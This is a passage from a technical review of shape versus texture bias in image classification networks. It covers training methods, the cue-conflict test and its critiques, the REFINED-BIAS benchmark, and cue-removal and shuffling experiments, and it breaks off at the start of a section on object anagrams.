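On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version of the training diet tuned for accuracy raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The balanced version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest version raised shape bias to 0.90. Results on ImageNet and on a smaller version of ecoset followed the same pattern. The balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

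These scores are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they aren't strictly comparable with scores computed from all answers together. Lu and colleagues say they show the strongest reliance on shape reported so far, although Gavrikov's group had already attributed human-level scores to classifiers built from image generators.

Contrast development produced most of the effect. On its own, it gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for the full diet in the same experiment. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong waves carry the large outlines of objects while weak ones carry mostly texture. Shuffling the ages over the course of training gave a lower shape bias, so the order of the stages also mattered.

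The strongest version also did better on IllusionBench, where the elements of a scene are arranged to form an object such as a cat or a guitar. It found the hidden object in 36.2% of images, against 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images. The benchmark is a useful check because the stylised network rarely found these larger shapes despite its high shape bias.

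*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to networks that learn from video without labels. The training images go from blurred to sharp and from grey to colour, and the frames stay in their natural order. Adding this stage before standard training improved object recognition and depth perception.

### Learning from event cameras and from language

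An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures, so edges stand out and uniform surfaces mostly disappear. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used a network trained on event recordings of ImageNet photographs as a teacher for an ordinary ResNet-34. The student saw the normal colour photographs and learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities:

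$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right measures how far the student's predictions are from its target, and $T$ is a temperature that evens out the probabilities before the comparison. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $T = 3$, the label term has a weight of 0.8 and the teacher term has a weight of 1.8.

The student's shape bias rose from 0.212 to 0.375, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Kihara and colleagues describe the student as approaching human behaviour, although it still relies more on texture than on shape. With a teacher trained on edge drawings computed from the photographs, shape bias rose only to 0.270.

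*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen language model in two ways. In the first, the model converts a written description of each class into a list of numbers, and training encourages the image network to treat classes as similar when their descriptions are similar. In the second, image features pass through a block of the language model on their way to the classifier. Both methods shifted answers from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images that the researchers made from a small version of ImageNet. The first method also raised accuracy on that dataset's ordinary images from 58.7% to 65.6%.

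### Whether shape bias makes networks more robust

Stylised training had increased both shape bias and resistance to some kinds of image damage, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed the second effect to the first. Mummadi and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on images that separated outlines from style. Some networks learned from edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the contours in a photograph, and others from edge maps painted in the style of an artwork. All of them also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged images. The answers below are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias follows from them:

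| Training images besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

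Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers. By this measure, training with edge maps produces more shape bias than training with stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order, but their main conclusion holds under both measures. Training with edge maps greatly increased shape bias but left the network slightly less robust than ordinary training did. Of the five networks trained on additional images, the most robust had the lowest shape bias.

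One explanation for the benefit of stylised images is that they act as strong data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the same photographs. The style varies from image to image, so the network must learn features that still work after large changes in colour, contrast and fine detail. Noise and fog change the same properties, so these features also help with damaged images, whether or not they describe shape. Meanwhile, the original texture stops predicting the label, which raises shape bias. The variety of styles can therefore increase both robustness to damage and shape bias without one causing the other. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

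In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, because architecture can also affect both shape bias and robustness. Networks with a higher shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On other tests, the trend often differed between networks trained to resist deliberate attacks and the rest. None of the biases they measured, including shape bias, could predict performance across all the tests, which included damaged images, sketches and attacks.

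Lu and colleagues' networks handled both damaged images and adversarial attacks better, but data augmentation may explain these gains too. When noise, blur or bad weather heavily degraded the images, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as an ordinary network. Its training images had been blurred and stripped of faint detail, so it had been trained on degraded images as well as acquiring a shape bias. Against the strongest version of one standard attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. That attack changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

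The benefit can depend on the type of damage. The event-camera student kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network under heavy JPEG compression, which removes fine texture, but less under heavy pixelation, which breaks up the edges it had learned to use.

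## Objections to the cue-conflict test and a rebuilt benchmark

Most published shape-bias scores use the images that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018 and their scoring ratio, so a flaw in either affects many papers. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) raised several of the main objections in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues added others, and Kim's group also built a replacement benchmark called REFINED-BIAS.

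### What the texture cue contains

Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with texture. In one of their examples, a boat has the texture of chairs. A network that labels the image "chair" may have recognised part of a chair.

For each class, Kim and colleagues compared how often networks recognised the shape in the cue-conflict images with how often they recognised it in silhouettes, which show only the outline, and in edge drawings. If the shape cue were clean, the cue-conflict results should match both of the others. They matched the results for edge drawings fairly well, but not those for silhouettes. Recognition of the texture cue was also partly correlated with recognition of shape. These correlations are rough because there are only 16 classes.

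Geirhos and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They define texture as an image region with the same statistics throughout, and they accept that such a region can contain small shapes, as their picture of many bottles does. By that definition, "chair" is a texture answer, but "texture bias" may also include a preference for local shape, and local shape is a large part of the evidence BagNet uses.

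### Texture in the background

In a cue-conflict image of a cat with elephant skin, the elephant texture also fills the background. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in any network that adds up evidence over positions. If the cat fills a third of the picture, the other two thirds still count towards "elephant".

Tartaglini and colleagues used the same kind of matching test as Ritter and colleagues, but with texture in place of colour, and faded the background to white in steps. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape only 2% of the time. With a white background, it did so slightly more than half the time, and the vision transformers reached 70% to 80%. Shape matching increased in every network as the background faded.

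Some of this shape preference could come from overlapping pixels, since an untrained ResNet-50 also matched by shape. But when the researchers moved the objects to random positions, all the networks still preferred shape. The preference was weaker for unfamiliar shapes filled with unfamiliar textures, and some networks preferred texture when these objects were large.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, kept the original scoring and an ordinary ResNet-50 and changed only the test images. The middle columns below follow from the shape bias and the share of answers matching either cue, both of which they report:

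| Test images | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1% | 51.7% | 21.4% |
| White background | 44.0% | 22.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 50.1% | 7.0% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 38.0% | 4.7% | 89.1% |

Removing the background triples the number of shape answers, so the network could recognise many shapes that the surrounding texture had overridden. Shrinking the object also favours shape, because halving its width halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter.

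Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial images with coloured circles, simple shapes and patterns. The networks tended to classify images by whichever features covered more pixels, and when the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the networks switched to the newly enlarged ones. Doshi and colleagues found that whitening the background raised shape bias across 86 networks by about as much as training on stylised images does.

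One reply to this objection is that networks still leaned towards texture, though less strongly, when Geirhos's and Baker's groups filled silhouettes with texture on a plain background. Tartaglini and colleagues answer that a filled silhouette loses the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, and may gain recognisable parts of another object. Style transfer keeps those inner contours. But as Wolff and Wolff acknowledge, a white background makes the outline stand out as well as removing texture, so their 66% isn't a neutral measurement either.

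The background also can't fully explain the difference between networks and people, because people chose shape on the original images despite the extra texture. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may be worse at separating an object from its surroundings. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes another experiment in which people learned new objects whose texture was the better guide to the category. People still favoured shape, unlike the networks.

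### What people saw and how they answered

Many cue-conflict images are hard to read. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in a sample of them. They were right about 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. The researchers also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

where $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all 16 categories equally often, 0.29 would mean that two raters named the same texture only about a third of the time.

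Geirhos and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. They had made sure that four networks recognised every source picture, but combining the pictures can hide either cue. In Kim and colleagues' examples, elephant skin hides a keyboard and clocks hide a bear.

This matters most for the human result. People chose shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, and one reason may be that they often couldn't tell what the texture was. Unclear textures explain the networks' texture bias less well, since they should have made texture answers rarer.

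The answer screen may also have pushed people towards shape. They clicked on one of 16 icons that resembled silhouettes, so someone who noticed both a cat's shape and elephant skin would find a cat's outline among the choices but no patch of skin. Tartaglini and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues both raise this objection. In Geirhos and colleagues' control experiments, people told to ignore the shape still often chose it, but this only partly answers the objection because they used the same icons and saw the same unclear textures. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own human experiment, but its images had no conflicting cues, so it can't show how much the icons mattered.

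### What the score leaves out

Kim and colleagues compare a network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture with one that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising shapes. In Wolff and Wolff's experiment, shrinking the object from 50% to 25% size reduced shape answers from 50% to 38%, but shape bias rose because texture answers fell faster.

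The same thing can happen when a network is damaged. Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

Another objection is that the benchmark limits answers to 16 categories. Suppose a network's first three guesses for an image of a cat are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". Rabbit isn't one of the categories, so the scoring ignores it and counts the answer as "cat". With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% under the restriction. The restriction therefore makes networks look much better at recognising both cues, but it doesn't explain the texture bias, since lifting it slightly raises ResNet-50's texture preference, from 0.78 to 0.82.

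Even a perfect score of this kind would not measure how much a network relies on each cue in ordinary photographs. Jiang, Luo and colleagues agree with Burgert's group on this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), but disagree with them about which cue convolutional networks rely on more.

### How REFINED-BIAS works

REFINED-BIAS shows shape and texture in separate images. Kim and colleagues chose 20 categories based on ImageNet classes. People identify ten of them, such as hourglasses and iPods, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, mainly by texture. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

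To make a shape image, a program separates the object from its background, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, avoiding the outline, and rearranges them. People then removed the images that had turned out badly, though the main results were nearly the same without this step.

The new images are much clearer. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

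The score depends on where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all the classes. For $N$ shape images, with the correct label at rank $r_i$ for image $i$,

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. A correct first guess earns 1, a correct second guess 1/2, and a label in hundredth place 1/100. The preference for shape is then

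$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{\text{shape sensitivity}}{\text{shape sensitivity} + \text{texture sensitivity}}$$

and texture preference is the remainder.

Suppose a network ranks the correct labels for three contour drawings 1st, 2nd and 10th. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. If it ranks the correct labels for three texture images 1st, 1st and 5th, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.73. Its shape preference is 0.53/(0.53 + 0.73) = 0.42. The preference is still a ratio, but the two sensitivities show whether the network recognises both cues well or neither.

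### What changes on the new benchmark

Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the old test. The network is about equally good at recognising the two kinds of image. Their detailed results include these networks:

| Network | Shape bias, old test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
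| BagNet-33 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, mixed augmentation | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The BagNets are a useful check. BagNet-9 uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and almost never recognises a contour drawing, but it recognises textures better than ResNet-50. Shape sensitivity rises with patch size among the BagNets, and convolutional networks in general tend to be more sensitive to shape when their receptive fields are wider.

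Mixed augmentation trains a network on blends of two photographs or on photographs with parts covered. The network in the table trained this way has a slightly lower shape bias than the standard ResNet-50 on the old test. On REFINED-BIAS it recognises both cues better, an improvement that a ratio alone can't show.

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny changes to an image that are meant to mislead it. On the cue-conflict test, it seemed to raise shape bias more than methods designed for that purpose. On REFINED-BIAS, 12 adversarially trained networks showed no significant change in shape preference. The strongly trained one in the table recognises both shape and texture less well than the standard network, so its high score on the cue-conflict test is poor evidence that it had learned more about shape.

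### Whether shape preference goes with accuracy

Researchers using the old test had reached opposite conclusions about whether a shape preference helps a network classify ordinary photographs, and Kim and colleagues reproduced both results. Among 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, those with a stronger texture preference were more accurate, in line with Gavrikov and Keuper's findings. Across different architectures with similar training, accuracy instead rose with shape preference, as in the comparison of 16 architectures by Hermann's group.

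The choice of networks helps explain the reversal. More than a third of the 32 ResNet-50s had undergone adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs and greatly raises shape bias on the old test, so shape bias becomes linked to low accuracy. In the comparison of architectures, the BagNets and other older networks combine low accuracy with low shape bias, which contributes to the opposite trend. Both trends can hold, since changing a network's training and changing its architecture can have different effects, but together they show that the old score isn't a general guide to accuracy.

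On REFINED-BIAS, shape preference correlated with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the 32 ResNet-50s, accuracy also rose with sensitivity to each cue separately, which suggests that the better training methods improve the use of both. Accuracy rose with both sensitivities within two families of large vision transformers too, but not across convolutional architectures. For example, ResNet-152 is more accurate than VGG-11 (78% against 70%) and more sensitive to shape (0.64 against 0.45), but less sensitive to texture (0.52 against 0.74).

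### Weaknesses of the new benchmark

The results depend on the hand-picked categories. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison of training methods with categories that neither shape nor texture clearly dominates, none of the four methods expected to increase shape preference had a significant effect, but adversarial training did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. But many ImageNet classes are more like the tabby cat, which has both a characteristic coat and shape. Results for hourglasses and strawberries may not apply to these classes.

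The test also measures sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture on different categories. If an image combines the shape of an hourglass with the texture of a strawberry, a network that has learned hourglasses better than strawberries will seem biased toward shape, even if it would use both cues equally for any single object.

Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected, such as more shape preference after contrastive learning (the kind of training SimCLR uses) and no change after adversarial training. These expectations are plausible, but they are hypotheses about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Some groups of networks were also small, with only three each for contrastive learning and for training designed to promote shape.

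A bigger concern is that the benchmark may no longer measure preference, because it never presents conflicting cues together. Kim and colleagues say that it still does, and more precisely than the old test, because a network's failure to recognise one of the cues no longer distorts the result. But a network can recognise two cues equally well on their own and still favour one when they conflict. Suppose an hourglass outline gives "hourglass" a logit of 4, a strawberry surface gives "strawberry" a logit of 6, and all other logits stay below 2. Each label ranks first when its cue appears alone, so both sensitivities are 1 and the shape preference is 0.5. If the logits add when the cues are combined, "strawberry" always ranks first and the shape bias on the old test is 0.

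ResNet-50's scores of 0.49 and 0.77 can therefore both be right. The first compares how well the network recognises each cue alone, and the second measures how often its answer matches the texture when the two cues are combined in one particular way.

REFINED-BIAS also doesn't separate local shape from global arrangement. Kim and colleagues count both as shape, and note that an iPod and a comic book have similar rectangular outlines but different details inside. A network could recognise the iPod drawing from those details alone. BagNet-33's low shape sensitivity of 0.24 comes entirely from pieces of contour that fit within 33 pixels.

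## What networks lose when shape, texture or colour is removed

In a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks need shape, texture and colour to classify ordinary photographs. They removed much of the shape, texture or colour from photographs and recorded how much accuracy each classifier lost. This loss measures the classifier's reliance on the missing information, which is different from its preference when two cues conflict. The cue-conflict test and REFINED-BIAS don't measure this reliance on ordinary photographs because both use unusual images.

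Removing one cue at a time can miss information that a network uses but can do without. Suppose a tabby's fur adds 5 to the logit for "cat", its outline adds 4, and the strongest rival label has a logit of 3. If either cue is removed from an ordinary photograph, the network still predicts "cat", because the remaining 4 or 5 is above 3. The measured reliance on each cue is zero, even though an equally strong texture from another class would outweigh the outline if the two conflicted.

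### How the researchers removed each cue

To remove shape, Burgert and colleagues cut each 224-pixel image into a grid of square pieces and shuffled them. They say that shuffling a 3 × 3 grid, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, removes global shape, and that shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, removes local shape. A piece from the 3 × 3 grid could hold nearly a third of an average-sized ImageNet object, and a piece from the 6 × 6 grid about a thirteenth, so a cat's face might stay whole in the first shuffle but probably not in the second.

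To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. This smooths fine fur but keeps the outline of an ear against a pale wall fairly sharp. Converting the image to greyscale removes colour.

They checked the shape and texture manipulations on 800 images with four measures, each equal to 1 for an unaltered image:

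| Manipulation | Local variance | Fine detail | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The first two metrics measure texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of high frequencies in the image. The other two measure shape by comparing edges with those at the same positions in the original. As intended, the filter mostly reduces texture and the shuffle mostly disrupts shape.

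However, the shape measures depend heavily on position. When Jiang and colleagues shifted an image sideways by five pixels, both scores fell sharply, although the object was still perfectly recognisable. The texture measures are capped at 1, so they can't register the extra edges that shuffling creates at the seams. The two manipulations also differ in strength, since the filter removes only about half of the measured texture.

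### People and networks on the same photographs

The main experiment used 16 everyday categories with 50 ImageNet photographs each. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, though the researchers had to add some pictures of airplanes, knives and ovens by hand. Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one of five versions: original, shuffled in either of the two ways, filtered or grey. As in the cue-conflict experiment, the image appeared for 200 milliseconds before visual noise replaced it. People then chose one of 16 written category names or a "not clear" button.

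For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals:

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
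| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. For the standard ResNet-50, this conclusion depends on the 6 × 6 shuffle, because the 3 × 3 shuffle reduces the network's accuracy slightly less than the texture filter does.

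With modern training, ResNet-50 retains more than twice as much of its performance after the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the large loss isn't inherent to the architecture. Architecture or size may still matter, because EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 retained only 24% and 22% despite modern training.

The threshold of 0.5 explains some of the difference between networks and people, because it counts a low-confidence correct answer as wrong. When the researchers instead took the category with the highest total, the standard ResNet-50 retained 36% after the 6 × 6 shuffle and ConvNeXtV2 retained 75%, almost as much as people. The order of the losses stayed much the same.

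The choice of photographs and categories probably makes texture look less important than it is on ImageNet as a whole. A confidently classified photograph is likely to contain plenty of evidence for its class, and with only 16 categories, mistaking a tabby for a Siamese does not count as an error. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 retained an average of 62% under the texture filter and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Some classes, including the Chesapeake Bay retriever, depended unusually strongly on texture, but the shuffle still reduced performance more than the filter did in 88% of classes. The shuffle had unusually little effect on some classes, including zebras, guacamole and stone walls.

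Burgert and colleagues also removed two kinds of information at once, which makes it harder for one cue to substitute for another. A ResNet-50 did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

### Medical and satellite images

The same method works on images that have no equivalent of a cat with elephant skin. According to BIFOLD's *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article from the Berlin institute behind the study, the project grew out of an attempt to compare networks for everyday photographs with networks for satellite images. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of each kind and on five medical ones. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they adjusted retained accuracy for guessing:

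$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

For example, if chance is 20% and accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, relative accuracy is 0.5, although the network still gets two thirds as many images right as before.

Networks for everyday photographs lost the most from shuffling. Most of the medical networks lost a lot when the images turned grey, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. The chest X-rays were already grey. The satellite networks depended more on texture than the others, and the filter hurt them on all five datasets. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeated patterns without a typical outline.

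Part of this contrast comes from training. In the main comparison, most of the photograph networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When satellite networks also started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed and up to 7% more when images were shuffled. The medical results also varied between datasets, and the network for retinal images averaged only 44% accuracy per class even on intact images, so it had little accuracy to lose.

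### What shuffling does to local features

Shuffling is meant to move local features without changing them, but it also cuts through many of them. Let the grid have $n$ pieces on each side, each $m$ pixels wide, in an image $W$ pixels wide. A window $r$ pixels wide can take $W-r+1$ positions in each direction, and $n(m-r+1)$ of those lie inside a single piece. The share of windows that survive intact is therefore

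$$\left(\frac{n\,(m-r+1)}{W-r+1}\right)^2$$

With a 6 × 6 grid, $m$ is 37. A 33-pixel window has 6 × 5 = 30 safe positions out of 192 in each direction, or 16%, and squaring this gives 2%. The same calculation for BagNet's three patch sizes gives:

| Window width | Intact, 3 × 3 grid | Intact, 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 84% | 65% |
| 17 pixels | 70% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 43% | 2% |

The 6 × 6 shuffle therefore changes the contents of nearly every patch that BagNet-33 uses, so BagNet-33 could lose much of its accuracy even though it doesn't use the positions of its patches. This means a large loss after the shuffle can't show that a network uses the arrangement of parts. Some damaged patches remain useful, since an ear tip with three pixels missing may still look like an ear. Nobody appears to have published a BagNet's accuracy on shuffled images, so the size of its loss is unknown.

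Because shuffling adds artificial edges, Burgert and colleagues ran a control experiment. They copied two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of a shuffled image and laid them over the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the strips cover about 12% of the pixels. The standard ResNet-50 retained 54% of its accuracy with the strips and 7% after the full shuffle, while ConvNeXtV2 retained 91% and 35%. As the researchers conclude, the seams alone don't explain the whole loss, but the strips were enough to cause about half of it in the standard ResNet-50. The control also leaves out another kind of damage, because in a shuffled image the two sides of a seam come from unrelated places.

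Vision transformers provide more direct evidence that cutting features matters. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut ImageNet photographs into grids of different sizes and shuffled the pieces. The transformers kept their accuracy better than convolutional networks. For models that divide an image into 196 patches, accuracy peaked when the shuffled pieces matched those patches. Shuffling then only moves the patches, whereas other grids can also cut through them. The 37-pixel pieces in Burgert and colleagues' test do not line up with a transformer's usual 16-pixel patches, so the transformers in their table also received damaged patches.

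Convolutional networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in how well they classify shuffled images. *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* (2024) tested a ResNet-50 that classified 80.9% of intact ImageNet images correctly. The network still classified 53.7% correctly when the images were shuffled in an 8 × 8 grid, although the pieces were only 28 pixels wide, too small to contain a 33-pixel window. With 16-pixel pieces, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

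Some networks have in effect been trained on images that resemble shuffled ones, because modern training often involves pasting part of one photograph into another, which creates straight seams and puts unrelated content side by side. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023), training a ConvNeXt on images that included patches from other photographs improved its accuracy on shuffled images, by more than 20% with the finest grids. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may affect their results. The improvement from 28% to 62% in ResNet-50 may therefore partly reflect training on images with seams rather than a reduced need for local shape.

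### Local shape and the bag of local features

Shuffling 37-pixel pieces of the image harmed the standard ResNet-50 far more than smoothing away fine detail did. If these networks relied mainly on texture, shuffling should have done less harm, because a piece of that size still contains plenty of texture, such as fur. This is evidence against the strong version of the texture claim, but it is weaker than the size of the difference implies because shuffling also damages texture where the pieces meet.

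The result fits a bag-of-features model that uses local shape, as BagNet does. Such a classifier would keep most of its accuracy when the pieces were large enough to hold its features and lose much of it when the cuts ran through those features. The standard ResNet-50 followed this pattern, retaining 83% with the 3 × 3 grid and 28% with the 6 × 6 grid. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023) had already proposed that networks use local but not global shape, to reconcile earlier experiments. Its tests supported this for purely feed-forward convolutional networks, but networks with residual or recurrent connections, including ResNets, showed a weak sensitivity to global shape that faded in the later layers.

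The 3 × 3 shuffle is a weak test of whether a network uses global arrangement. People retained 97% of their accuracy, so the pieces must usually contain enough information to identify one of 16 categories without the overall layout. A network could use layout in ordinary photographs and still do well on shuffled ones by relying on the pieces. Object anagrams, in which the same pieces form two different objects, test arrangement more directly.

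Other researchers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from shuffled images. Mummadi and colleagues treated low accuracy on them as a sign of shape bias. With a 4 × 4 grid, their ordinary ResNet-18 classified 67% of the images correctly, compared with 38% for a network trained on stylised images and 34% for one trained on edge maps. They compared networks with one another and so judged the ordinary one the most texture-biased. Burgert and colleagues compared the effects of different manipulations on the same network, and they interpreted a large loss of accuracy as reliance on shape. The stylised network's result may also depend on the details of the experiment, since Kihara and colleagues found that such a network responded to shuffling much as an ordinary one did.

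### Matching the strength of the manipulations

Comparing manipulations is fair only if they remove similar amounts of useful information. A strong shuffle will do more damage than a mild filter even to a network that depends equally on shape and texture. Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a measure of how far a manipulation blurs the differences between categories. They described each image with fixed features that record patterns at several scales in different regions, then found the combinations of features that best separated the 16 categories in the unaltered images. The separation is

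$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}$$

and the damage done by a manipulation is $1 - J_{\text{altered}}/J_{\text{original}}$. If $J$ falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion that bends the image without cutting it, and replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

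This reversal shows that the ranking of shape and texture depends on the manipulations used, but not which ranking is right. Blur softens contours as well as fur, so some of the loss may come from missing local shape. The distortion bends a cat's ears but largely leaves them above its eyes, so it hardly tests global arrangement. The damage measure is also uncertain. It uses up to 512 features fitted to only 800 images, which can exaggerate how well separated the original categories are. A neural network may also need different information from the kind the measure records. Jiang and colleagues accept that their result depends on the manipulations and features they chose. Burgert and colleagues say that shape, texture and colour overlap too much for any manipulation to isolate one completely.

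### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided seams by detecting local features in an intact image and only then changing their positions. They joined two networks. The first resembled a BagNet and had a limited receptive field, from 11 pixels upwards. The second combined the first network's features across the whole image. Shuffling the features between the two networks left the features themselves undamaged.

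On ImageNet, adding the second network improved accuracy somewhat when the features were in their proper places, but not when the researchers trained it on features in a fixed scrambled order. Part of the benefit therefore came from how the features were arranged. When the researchers trained the second network normally and scrambled the features only at test time, accuracy fell most on human sketches, less on ImageNet, and least on a dataset of animal photographs. Swapping only neighbouring features reduced accuracy much less.

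The effect of scrambling also varied widely between ImageNet classes. With 11-pixel features, some classes kept 91% of their score after scrambling and others only 5%. Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields were among the least affected, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most. A convolutional network can act much like a bag of features for one class and depend on the arrangement of features for another.

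The arrangements that mattered were mostly fairly small. Even for sketches, widening the first network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels brought little improvement. Farahat and colleagues infer that the networks combine small features into medium-sized ones, such as the side of a horse's head. They found no evidence that the networks represent the shape of the whole object.

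## Object anagrams: a test of sensitivity to global arrangement

An object anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures show a complete animal, whereas a shuffled photograph has broken features at every seam. Doshi and colleagues used object anagrams to test 86 networks, after two earlier groups had tried to isolate global arrangement in other ways.

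### Flipped silhouettes

In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder published an experiment with images they called Frankensteins. They cut an animal's silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear's legs might then point the opposite way from its head, while most of its local contours stayed the same. Baker (2022) separately released the raw data, which cover whole silhouettes, fragmented ones and Frankensteins.

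The Frankensteins confused people but not the networks, according to York University's *Study: Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022). Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to the flip. None of the networks accurately predicted people's answers to individual images.

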